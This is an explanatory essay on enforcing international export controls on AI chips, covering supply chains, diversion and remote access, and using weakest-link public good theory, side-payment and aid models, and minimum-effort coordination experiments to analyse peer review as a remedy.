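# Weakest-Link Problems in International Control of AI Compute, and Peer Review as a Remedy

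## AI chips, export controls and the least diligent country

Compute is the processing capacity, mainly advanced AI chips in data centres, that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the most capable of these chips, chiefly to keep them from China. The restriction has to hold in every country that a chip can pass through or whose data centres rent out their chips over the internet. These countries' checks on buyers range from careful to almost none. A barred buyer can go through the country that checks least, so the controls as a whole may be only as strict as that country's checks. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. One possible remedy is peer review, in which governments inspect one another's performance.

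### What an AI chip is, and why governments control it

An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. Leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a release price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100, its 2022 flagship, and a power draw of around 1,000 watts for a chip at full load. The largest AI projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. A hundred thousand chips at 1,000 watts each draw 100 megawatts, before cooling.

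*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other things AI developers need, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. It rates only compute high on all four properties that matter for control. Large clusters are detectable because of their size and electricity use. Chips are excludable because a government can keep a physical object from someone, whereas anyone who has a file can copy it. Chips are also quantifiable, since officials can count them and look up their specifications, and very few companies can make them.

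The first of these properties applies more to data centres than to chips. A hall full of servers shows up in electricity bills and satellite images, but a crate of servers in a freight warehouse looks like any other crate, and that is the stage at which chips are diverted. The advantage also may not last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips as a strong point for governing AI but adds that the types of compute useful for AI development could change.

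### From the designer to the user

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips in the United States, and Huawei designs them in China. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by the end of 2025, and that Nvidia accounted for about half of them by number and over 66 per cent by computing capacity.

Most designers own no factories and send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC in turn depends on other companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features onto silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step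 called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025.

Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into servers. They build those for the American market mostly in Taiwan and Mexico. Taiwan supplied 36 per cent of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5 per cent, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*, which draws on research by the bank Banamex. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, calculates that products for building and running AI infrastructure made up 23 per cent of all US imports in 2025.

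Beyond this point, chips reach their users by many more routes. The big cloud companies buy in bulk, while smaller customers go through distributors and resellers, who may be in a different country from both the factory and the final data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest belonged to others, including small cloud firms and Chinese companies. The Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The company that owns the chips may not be the one that uses them. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon.

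A single chip may come under the law of the country that designed it, the countries that made its parts, the country that assembled the server, a trading country where a distributor resold it, the country that hosts the data centre, and the home country of the customer who logs in.

A country that wants to make advanced chips needs every one of the inputs, so a firm refusal by one supplier is enough to stop it if nobody else sells that input. The Netherlands, for example, could in principle act alone to deny a buyer the world's best lithography machines. Where several countries make comparable tools or memory, they have to refuse together. This is why *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China without Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Buying finished chips is much easier, because the buyer needs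 only one willing seller in one country.

### Licences, diversion and remote access

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries, buyers or uses. Each licence permits a specific transaction. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the controls on chips. Most American exports need no licence, and according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, the exporter must determine whether a product requires one and research what the buyer will do with it. Enforcement therefore begins with a private company that has a financial interest in approving its own customer.

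US export controls cover Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with US technology. BIS widened this rule in 2020 to cover chips that foreign firms made for Huawei, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. A version for advanced computing chips now applies worldwide. American inspectors do not have the same reach, so once a server is in another country, finding out where it went next usually requires that country's customs officers, police and company registry.

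Diversion means passing controlled chips to a barred buyer through a country or company allowed to receive them. A trading firm might order servers for a data centre in its own country, take delivery, and ship them on with new paperwork. The original sale looks lawful to the exporter. BIS considered the practice common enough to publish its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade, concludes that China has kept acquiring restricted chips by exploiting gaps in coordination and enforcement between jurisdictions.

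Remote access lets a customer in one country use chips in another over a network, paying by the hour or by contract, without any chip crossing a border. This is an ordinary way to obtain compute, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements show, so a government cannot treat it as suspicious in itself. Customs officers have nothing to inspect, and the evidence of who used the chips is in the data centre operator's customer records. For years, American controls on selling chips did not clearly extend to renting them, as *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Washington think tank IAPS, explains. The bill of that name would close this gap. In the wording put forward by Lawler (2026) in *Remote Access Security Act*, remote access covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item "through a network connection" from a different physical location. BIS acted separately in November 2026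 with a rule on remote access through data centres in third countries.

### What the controls are for, and who objects

According to the Congressional Research Service, US measures since 2018 have sought to sustain American leadership in chips and AI while slowing China's development of competing capabilities. Officials link this effort to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to turn commercial technology to military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it controls the chips because they could be used in military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

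Other supporters care less about which country leads than about whether anyone can govern AI at all. Sastry and colleagues argue that policymakers could use compute to see who is developing powerful systems, influence who gets the resources to build them, and enforce rules against reckless development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* applies the idea to treaties. If governments can account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that those chips are being used harmlessly, they can be confident that nobody is developing dangerous AI in secret.

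Slowing China and verifying a treaty ultimately call for different systems. Slowing China only requires knowing that a chip is not serving a Chinese company, while verifying a treaty requires knowing where all the chips are, including those in the United States and China, and China would have to take part. Both require someone to establish who holds the chips in third countries, which a lax country fails to do.

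China's government rejects the controls outright. In November 2026 its foreign ministry called the latest American restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). On the same day the commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). US allies and industry also protested when the Biden administration proposed a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

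Some American critics think broad controls defeat their own purpose. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that chip companies need world markets to pay for research, and that every sale denied to an American firm is an opening for a Chinese one. It cites the $5.5 billion loss Nvidia reported from a single restriction. ITIF expected Huawei's newer chips to match the H100 at 60 to 70 per cent of the cost. But it accepts controls aimed at China's military and favours allied limits on chipmaking machines. The replacement of American chips by Chinese ones that ITIF feared had not gone very far by 2025, when Huawei's chips were roughly 6 per cent of the total on Epoch AI's figures, though one year's share is weak evidence about the next ten.

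Chips may also matter less than the focus on controlling them implies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model for far less money than its American rivals by using memory and training data more cleverly. On this view, better algorithms let a developer work around a shortage of hardware. The commentary still accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese developers' computing resources, and expects the controls to remain a key tool. It does not discuss how efficiency also makes leaks more damaging. If a developer can do more with each chip, each diverted chip is more useful, so a leak of a given size undermines the controls more.

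Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute, but they warn that it could reduce privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips.

### The fifth country

Suppose five countries may import advanced chips on condition that the chips never reach a barred buyer. Four of them catch 90 per cent of attempted diversions. The fifth writes down the importer's name, never asks who the end user is, and catches 10 per cent. Smugglers all go to the fifth country, so the group stops 10 per cent of attempts, compared with the 74 per cent it would stop if smugglers picked a country at random.

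If the four careful countries hire more inspectors and raise their rate to 99 per cent, the group's average rises to about 81 per cent, but just as many chips reach the barred buyer as before. If instead the fifth country alone improves, from 10 per cent to 50, the group stops half of all attempts.

This strict weakest-link model overstates the problem. An exporter will ask questions if a small country with no large data centres suddenly orders 50,000 chips, so smugglers cannot push unlimited volume through one place. Careful countries therefore still do some good by closing the other routes, though how much is an empirical question. Congressman Mike Lawler, the sponsor of the remote access bill, used the same metaphor in a January 2026 statement published by his office, saying that US export controls are "only as strong as the weakest link". He was referring to a gap in American law, but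 the same reasoning applies to gaps in other countries' enforcement. The November 2026 rule named Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil as diversion risks.

The fifth country does not check because it would have to pay the inspectors and its traders would lose business, while the benefit would go to every country that wants the controls to hold. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because nobody in the group can be excluded from it and one member's use leaves no less for the rest. Public goods differ in how individual contributions combine.

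- Sometimes the sum counts. A tonne of carbon dioxide that one country does not emit helps the climate as much as a tonne that another does not emit.
- Sometimes only the largest contribution counts. Once one laboratory has discovered a vaccine and published the formula, a second, lesser effort adds nothing.
- Sometimes the smallest counts. A disease survives in the country that vaccinates least, and can spread again from there.

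Stopping chip diversion looks most like eradicating a disease, but every country gains when a disease disappears. China's government, by contrast, sees effective chip controls as harmful to China, and a trading country with no stake in the rivalry may see them as other countries' concern. The controls are therefore a public good only for the countries that want them. They depend on enforcement by more countries than want them to succeed, and a country that lacks inspectors needs different treatment from one that has them but would rather keep the trade.

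Peer review is one way to put pressure on the least diligent country without commanding it. States agree on a standard, officials from several of them examine how far one member meets it, and the findings go to the other members and often to the public. The usual model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews countries against them. FATF faces a problem similar to that of chip export controls, since a launderer turned away by careful banks in four countries will look for a careless one in a fifth. FATF cannot fine a government or close a bank, but it can publish a list of countries with serious deficiencies, and banks and investors may then cut back their business in those countries.

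## What weakest-link theory predicts and which remedies it allows

The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the theory of weakest-link goods in 1983 using an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant can build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so the lowest dyke determines everyone's protection and any extra height on the others is wasted.

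A two-person version shows how this differs from ordinary free riding. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces it from a textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer. Building costs each person 1, and each gains 2 if both build and nothing otherwise. If both build, each comes out 1 ahead. Neither can do better by leaving the work to the neighbour, because the neighbour's dyke is useless without one's own. Both building is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person can gain by changing only their own choice. Unfortunately, neither building is also an equilibrium, because someone who builds alone loses 1, while someone who doesn't build loses nothing.

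Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares weakest-link goods with goods where efforts add up, using the example of computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's work. When efforts add up, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. When only the lowest effort counts, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone.

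### Why everyone matches the lowest effort

Enforcement comes in degrees, so a model of it needs more than a choice between building and not building. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, give each country i the payoff

Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ), where Q is the smallest of all the qᵢ.

Here qᵢ is country i's effort, such as how thoroughly it checks chip buyers, and Cᵢ is the cost of that effort. Q is the whole group's protection, and Bᵢ is the value of that protection to country i. Each country bears the cost of its own effort, but its benefit depends only on the lowest effort in the group. Each additional unit of protection adds no more benefit than the last, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

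Every country then has a preferred level, the effort it would choose if all the others were certain to match it. At that level, the cost of one more unit of effort equals its benefit. For example, if country i's benefit is bᵢQ and its cost is qᵢ²/2, one more unit of protection is always worth bᵢ and one more unit of effort costs about qᵢ, so its preferred level is bᵢ. A country with b = 10 prefers an effort of 10, and one with b = 2 prefers 2.

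Suppose three countries have b = 10, 2 and 2, and all make an effort of 1. If one country alone raises its effort to 1.5, the minimum is still 1, so it does more for no extra benefit. If it lowers its effort to 0.5, the minimum falls too, and it loses more in benefit than it saves in cost, because it was already below its preferred level. No country therefore gains by changing its effort alone. The same reasoning works at 0, 0.5 and 2. It fails at 3, where a country with b = 2 gets 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 and could get 2 by lowering its effort to 2. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove that, in general, the equilibria are exactly the situations in which all countries make the same effort, at any level from zero up to the lowest preferred level in the group.

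All the countries rank these equilibria in the same order. The three earn 9.5, 1.5 and 1.5 at an effort of 1, and 18, 2 and 2 at an effort of 2. Every country gains when all raise their effort together, because none of these equilibria exceeds any country's preferred level. Hirshleifer thought this made the best equilibrium the natural one to expect, and Varian gives a supporting argument. If countries act one after another and can see what the earlier ones did, each knows that the next will match it up to the lowest preferred level, so none has a reason to start lower, and the best equilibrium is the only one.

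There are good reasons to doubt that countries acting at the same time would reach the best equilibrium. A country with b = 2 that makes an effort of 2 earns 2 if its partners do the same, but loses 2 if any of them lapses to zero. With an effort of 1, it would earn 1.5 or lose 0.5. The lower effort therefore earns 0.5 less if no partner lapses and loses 1.5 less if one does, so it is the better choice when the chance of a lapse is above one in four. If each partner has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing, six partners are enough to pass that threshold. Large groups are thus more fragile than small ones, even if every member is well-meaning. Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported the idea that players settle on the best equilibrium.

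*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) proposes addressing this lack of trust by having players commit in advance to a rule that makes their own effort depend on everyone else's. Many such rules would work in a weakest-link game, but the one that stands out is to match the lowest effort among the others. A country bound by that rule can't waste effort when a partner lapses. The rule does nothing, though, about a country that wants a low level of effort in the first place.

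### Equal countries and unequal ones

Suppose all three countries have b = 2. Their joint payoff at a common effort Q is 6Q − 3Q²/2, which is highest at Q = 2. Each country also prefers that level, so they only have to coordinate on it. Caparrós and Finus show that this holds for identical countries generally, and Varian shows that it holds for any number of them. By contrast, even identical countries do too little to provide a good like a stable climate.

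This result does not hold when countries differ. With b = 10, 2 and 2, the joint payoff is 14Q − 3Q²/2, which is highest at Q = 14/3, or about 4.67, but the countries reach at most 2 by themselves. In general, the best joint level lies between the lowest and highest preferred levels, while countries acting alone reach at most the lowest.

The gap tends to widen as a group grows. Varian considers people who value a system equally but have different costs of effort. The best joint level of effort depends on their average cost, but the level they reach when each acts alone depends on the highest cost. If new members come from the same population as the old ones, the average stays about the same, while the highest cost rises whenever a new member's cost exceeds everyone else's.

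Caparrós and Finus show why a treaty alone doesn't raise the low level. Raising Q above the lowest preferred level always makes the least willing country worse off, so that country gains by leaving any agreement that requires this. Agreements that require nothing beyond the lowest preferred level are stable but change nothing. To raise Q, the least willing country has to get something in return or be made worse off for staying low.

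### Goods that depend mostly on the smallest effort

Few real cases are as strict as the dykes, and with chip smuggling too the careful countries' checks still do some good. Cornes (1993) proposed a family of weaker-link goods for such cases, and Cornes and Hartley work out what happens with them. The level of the good is

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where each g is a country's effort, the β are weights, and ρ is a number that sets how much the small efforts matter. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, G approaches the minimum.

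Suppose ρ = −1 and two countries have equal weights of one half, with the careful country making an effort of 10 and the lax one an effort of 2. G is then 3.33. Raising the careful country's effort to 11 would increase G to 3.38, while raising the lax country's effort to 3 would increase it to 4.62. The extra unit adds 25 times as much to G in the lax country, though it still adds a little in the careful one.

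With ρ below 1 and fairly ordinary assumptions about preferences, Cornes and Hartley prove that there is only one equilibrium rather than a whole range, but it is often a poor one. Consider three identical countries with b = 6, equal weights of one third and the same cost of q²/2. Starting from equal efforts, a country that adds one unit alone raises G by only a third of a unit, so it stops when its marginal cost, q, reaches a third of 6. All three settle at 2, although each would be better off if all were at 6. This stays true however close the good comes to a strict weakest link. The claim that identical countries need only coordinate therefore depends on the lowest effort alone determining the good. If the lowest effort counts most but the others also count, identical countries do too little, and the shortfall grows with the number of countries.

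Brooks makes a different objection, that an inhabitant of Anarchia can build a dyke around their own plot. If two owners divide a square island down the middle, each has two side-lengths of coast, and the border between them is one side-length. An owner who wants a higher dyke than the neighbour does can build along the border as well. That takes three lengths instead of two, but it keeps the plot dry whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour builds two more lengths, which makes five on an island that needs only four. Part of the gain from acting together is therefore saving the fifth length. Brooks shows that acting separately can be better if the neighbour cares very little about flooding.

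The objection is fair, and it applies beyond dykes. A careful country can sometimes cut itself off from a lax one, for example by refusing to ship chips there, but it loses trade by doing so. If that loss is small enough to accept, the lax country no longer sets the level of protection for everyone. Experimenters have also tested this kind of exclusion in the laboratory.

### Paying a poorer country

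A country may contribute little to a public good because it is poor, even if it wants the good as much as other countries do. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, ask when a purely selfish rich country would give it money. If the total supply of the good is the sum of countries' contributions, and contributing costs the same everywhere, the money makes no difference. The recipient raises its contribution by the amount of the gift, the donor cuts its own by the same amount, and no country is better or worse off. Economists call this the neutrality theorem.

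With a weakest-link good, the donor can gain from its own gift. Let f′ be the share of an extra dollar that the poor country would spend on the good. A gift of one dollar then raises the group's level by f′. It costs the donor 1 + f′ dollars, because the donor must also spend f′ to match the poor country's increase. So the donor gains from a first small gift if it would give up more than (1 + f′)/f′ dollars of its own consumption for one more unit of the good. This threshold is 3 dollars if the poor country spends half of each extra dollar on the good, and 11 dollars if it spends a tenth.

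Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, work this out for two countries that share Cobb-Douglas preferences, a standard form. Each country's utility is proportional to c^(1−α)G^α, where c is its private consumption, G is the public good and α lies between 0 and 1. Each country would like to spend a share α of its wealth on the good, and no more. That share is a smaller amount for the poorer country, so the poorer country's contribution sets the level of the public good.

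If the rich country gives money until the poor one owns a share x of their combined wealth w, the level becomes αxw. The rich country has (1 − x)w left, spends αxw of it on matching the poor country, and consumes the remaining (1 − x − αx)w. Its utility from this level and consumption is highest when x = α/(1 + α). The rich country therefore gains by topping the poor country up to that share if it starts below it, and gives nothing if it starts above.

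For example, suppose combined wealth is 100, α is one half, and the poor country's wealth is 10. The threshold is one third of combined wealth, or 33.3. Without a gift, the poor country spends 5 on the public good, and the rich country matches it with 5 and consumes the remaining 85. With a gift of 23.3, which brings the poor country to the threshold, both spend 16.7 on the good and the rich country consumes 50. If utility is the square root of the product of consumption and the public good, the rich country's utility rises from 20.6 to 28.9 and the poor country's from 5 to 16.7, so the rich country benefits from giving even if it cares only about itself.

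An α of one half is very high, however, since no country would spend half its wealth on border checks. If the good takes only 1 per cent of wealth, the rich country sends money only if the poor one has less than about 1 per cent of their combined wealth, because the poor country would spend 99 cents of each extra dollar on other things. Jayaraman and Kanbur point out that a donor would do better to tie the money to its purpose, but a tied gift requires monitoring and a penalty that the donor will actually impose.

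An untied gift also doesn't change the behaviour of a country that has enough money but doesn't care. In the model with payoffs Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ), extra money doesn't change how much effort a country prefers, so a payment can influence effort only if it depends on that effort.

### Sending inspectors instead of money

A donor can avoid the problem of diverted money by making an in-kind transfer, such as inspectors, equipment or training. Vicary and Sandler (2002) compared in-kind transfers with money in a two-stage game where countries first choose their transfers and then their own contributions. According to Lei and colleagues' summary of the result, money can leave both countries better off than in-kind transfers when the two countries are equally efficient at producing the good. The argument for money is even stronger if the recipient can produce the good more cheaply, for example by hiring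 inspectors at local wages.

Lei and colleagues solve the same game for their Cobb-Douglas countries. When the poor country's share of wealth is in the middle of the range, between 18 and 33 per cent if α is one half, donating inspectors has the same effect as giving money. The poor country replaces some of its own inspectors with the donated ones and spends the savings on something else. Below that range, the rich country pays for the good in both countries and the poor one stops contributing.

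The case in which the poor country holds 10 of the combined wealth of 100 falls below that line. With in-kind aid, the rich country spends 22.5 at home and 22.5 in the poor country, so the level rises to 22.5, compared with 16.7 when it sent money. The rich country's utility is 31.8, against 28.9 with money. The poor country's utility is 15, against 16.7 with money, so it would prefer money, although either kind of aid leaves it far better off than none. In-kind aid gives the donor more protection because the recipient can't divert an inspector to other uses, as it can with money.

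This advantage is greatest for goods that take up a small part of national budgets, as export enforcement does. With α at 1 per cent, the rich country sends money only if the poor one has less than about 1 per cent of their combined wealth, but it has a reason to provide the poor country's share of the good directly whenever that country has less than about 19 per cent. Both figures come from a two-country model with one particular utility function, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. Still, the difference between them is large enough to suggest that donors who want better enforcement should favour sending people and equipment over money. Lei and colleagues also compared the two kinds of aid in a laboratory experiment.

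In-kind help brings back the problem of free riding. Once others can supply a country's effort for it, the checks in that country depend on the sum of everyone's contributions. Caparrós and Finus note that such transfers essentially turn a weakest-link good into a summation good, and people free ride on summation goods. The recipient in the example cut its own spending from 5 to zero. Where there are several possible donors, each may wait for another to send the inspectors.

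### Side payments and who stays in the group

Caparrós and Finus study agreements in which members pay one another for effort. Countries first decide whether to join. Members then choose the effort that maximises their joint payoff, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. The group's level is still the lowest effort of any country, member or outsider. A member's outside payoff is what it would get if it alone left and the remaining members carried on without it.

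If the members' total payoff is at least the sum of what each would get by leaving, the money can be divided so that every member has a reason to stay. If the total is smaller, any division leaves at least one member better off leaving.

The countries with b = 10, 2 and 2 pass this test. The calculation goes as follows.

- Alone, they reach Q = 2 and earn 18, 2 and 2, a total of 22.
- Together, they choose Q = 14/3. The total payoff is 14 × 14/3 − 3 × (14/3)²/2 = 32.67. Before any payments, the keen country earns 35.78 and each of the others loses 1.56.
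- If the keen country leaves, the other two want a level of 2, so Q falls to 2 and the leaver gets 18.
- If one of the reluctant countries leaves, the other two would like a level of (10 + 2)/2 = 6, but the leaver makes an effort of only 2. Q falls to 2 and the leaver gets 2.

Without an agreement, the countries' payoffs total 18 + 2 + 2 = 22, well below the 32.67 they total with one. Each reluctant country needs a payment of at least 3.56 to stay, which raises its payoff from −1.56 to 2. The keen country can pay both and keep 28.67, 10.67 more than it gets with no agreement.

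The agreement among all three countries fails if one of the reluctant countries becomes keen as well, so that b = 10, 10 and 2. Together the three would choose Q = 22/3, or 7.33, for a total payoff of 22²/6 = 80.67. If the reluctant country leaves, Q falls to 2 and that country gets 2, as before. If one of the keen countries leaves, the remaining two would choose a level of (10 + 2)/2 = 6. The leaver matches that level at its own cost, pays nothing to the others, and earns 60 − 18 = 42. Giving each country at least what it could get by leaving would therefore take 42 + 42 + 2 = 86, more than the 80.67 available.

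The two keen countries can't pay the reluctant one enough to join. The reluctant country would lose 12.22 at the joint optimum but gain 2 by staying outside, so it needs a payment of 14.22 to be equally well off. Each keen country earns 46.44 before payments and won't accept less than 42, so together they can offer at most 8.89.

Most of the gain is still achievable, because an agreement between one keen country and the reluctant one is stable. It produces Q = 6 and a total payoff of 78 for the three countries, against 38 with no agreement and 80.67 with a complete one. The keen member pays the reluctant one at least 8 and keeps up to 34, while the keen outsider pays nothing and gets 42. Either keen country would rather pay than have nobody pay, which would leave it with 18, but each would much prefer the other to pay. They could therefore delay the agreement for years by waiting for each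 other.

Caparrós and Finus prove that this partial success is general. When countries differ and can pay one another, at least one stable agreement always raises the level and leaves everyone better off than with no agreement. Economists have no equally general guarantee for ordinary public goods.

The second group may have failed partly because it had more at stake, but the distribution of benefits also matters. Two further groups, with the same total benefit of 14 as the first, show this.

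| Values of b | Level reached alone | Total payoff alone | Total payoff together | Sum of outside payoffs | Can all three stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2 | 2 | 22 | 32.67 | 22 | Yes, with 10.67 to spare |
| 10, 3, 1 | 1 | 12.5 | 32.67 | 23 | Yes, with 9.67 to spare |
| 6, 6, 2 | 2 | 22 | 32.67 | 34 | No, short by 1.33 |
| 10, 10, 2 | 2 | 38 | 80.67 | 86 | No, short by 5.33 |

The groups with b = 10, 2, 2 and b = 6, 6, 2 have the same total interest, the same best level and the same potential gain from cooperation. In the first, a single country holds most of the interest and knows that nothing will happen unless it pays. In the second, two countries hold most of the interest, and each can hope that the other will pay. Caparrós and Finus find more generally that the easiest group to hold together has many countries with similar, fairly low preferred levels and one country far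 above them. A single country far below the rest makes the group harder to hold together.

The same effect can make a larger group more stable than a smaller one. In one of their examples, which uses a more complicated benefit function, three countries with b = 4, 5 and 5 can't sustain an agreement. Adding a fourth with b = 10 makes an agreement among all four possible, because the fourth gains enough to pay the others.

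Agreements that are easier to sustain may also be less valuable. Going from b = 10, 3, 1 to b = 10, 2, 2 makes the agreement slightly more stable, but it reduces the gain over acting alone from 20.17 to 10.67, because the countries in the more even group do better on their own. Caparrós and Finus find that this paradox of cooperation, which the economist Scott Barrett had described for environmental treaties, can also arise with weakest-link goods. The pattern doesn't always hold, since the groups with b = 10, 2, 2 and b = 6, 6, 2 have the same gain but only one of them is stable.

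All of these calculations assume that the remaining members carry on after someone leaves, which is a very mild punishment. Suppose instead that the whole agreement ended. In the group with b = 10, 10, 2, a keen country that left would then get only 18, so the outside payoffs would be 18 + 18 + 2 = 38 and all three would stay. But the threat to end the agreement is hard to believe, because once one keen country has left, the other can earn up to 34 by continuing to pay the reluctant one and only 18 by leaving too.

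### Penalties in place of payments

Penalties can also raise the lowest effort. Varian borrows a rule from negligence law in which a court sets a standard of care, and when the system fails, anyone who fell short of the standard pays for the others' losses. If the standard is set at the level of care that is best for the group, each person does best by meeting it as long as the others do too. Making people pay for any failure, even if they took care, does not generally work for a weakest-link good. The standard also gives people a level of care to expect from one another, which helps with the coordination problem that even equal countries have.

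States have no such court, but a rough version of the calculation still applies. In the group with b = 10, 2, 2, a reluctant country gains 3.56 by dropping back from the joint level to its own preferred one. Any larger penalty, whether a fine, lost trade or a damaged reputation, would keep it at the joint level. The keen country would also save its 7.11 in side payments. But the reluctant country would lose 1.56 instead of earning 2, so it would not agree to this freely. Penalties work on countries that can't escape them, or that get other benefits from membership they don't want to lose.

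### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that every country benefits from the good. A country with no stake in it would choose zero effort, and because the lowest effort sets the level, the group would achieve nothing without payments. Payments could still solve this, because with b = 10, 2 and 0 the best joint level is 4, which gives a total payoff of 24, while the outside payoffs add up to 11.5. But the indifferent country would have to receive 8, the full cost of its effort, whereas 3.56 was enough for a country with b = 2. A country harmed by the good would also want compensation for that harm.

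The remedies also require that countries can observe one another's effort and know one another's costs. A country cannot pay for an inspection, punish its absence or promise to match it without knowing whether it took place. Costs are harder to observe than effort, and a country that hopes for a payment has a reason to exaggerate them. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* analyses a weakest-link good where each participant knows only its own cost. There are still several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient, although the participants are alike before they learn their costs. Equal countries can therefore no longer rely on coordination alone when costs are private.

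The third assumption is that nobody is trying to make the defence fail. The sea rises equally against every dyke, but a smuggler looks for the country with the weakest controls and may bribe officials there to weaken them further. Varian sketches a case with an attacker, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. If the defender's cost is lower than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker has the better ratio, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps trying anyway. A level of effort that was sufficient last year can therefore become insufficient, even if no country does less, because the chips have become more valuable to smugglers.

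## Laboratory experiments on groups limited by their lowest contributor

In theory, a group with a weakest-link good can settle anywhere between no effort and the effort its least willing member prefers. Since the late 1980s, economists have paid people to play such games to find out where groups settle and what changes that. Most of these experiments use the minimum-effort game, in which each player pays for their own effort and the group's lowest effort sets the reward for everyone.

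Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, designed the version that most later experimenters copied. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In dollars, the player then earns

0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60.

Part of the payoff table looks like this. The blank cells cannot occur, because a player's own effort counts towards the lowest.

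| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | | | 0.70 |

All players have the same payoffs, so in theory the group only has to coordinate. If everyone picks 7, each earns $1.30, almost twice what each earns if everyone picks 1. But picking 7 is risky. Compared with picking 1, it earns a player 60 cents more if all the others also pick 7 and 60 cents less if anyone picks 1. Picking 7 is the better bet only if there is more than an even chance that every other player will pick it. That takes modest trust when there is one other player, but with 14 others who choose independently, each has to be about 95 per cent likely to pick 7.

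### Large groups and pairs

*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes how undergraduates at Texas A&M University played for ten rounds in groups of 14 to 16. After each round they usually learned only the group's lowest effort. Their first choices varied widely, but 72 per cent of the students had dropped to an effort of 1 within the ten rounds.

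The players had understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84 per cent of them chose 7 straight away, and 96 per cent had reached it by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 per cent fell to 1 within five rounds. This is discouraging for anyone thinking of subsidising enforcement, because high effort did not outlast the subsidy.

The same students did far better in pairs. When they kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. Small group size therefore seems to help most when members expect to meet again.

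Later experiments confirmed the effect of group size. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) compiled the lowest effort levels from the fifth round of several studies that used variants of this game.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
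| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

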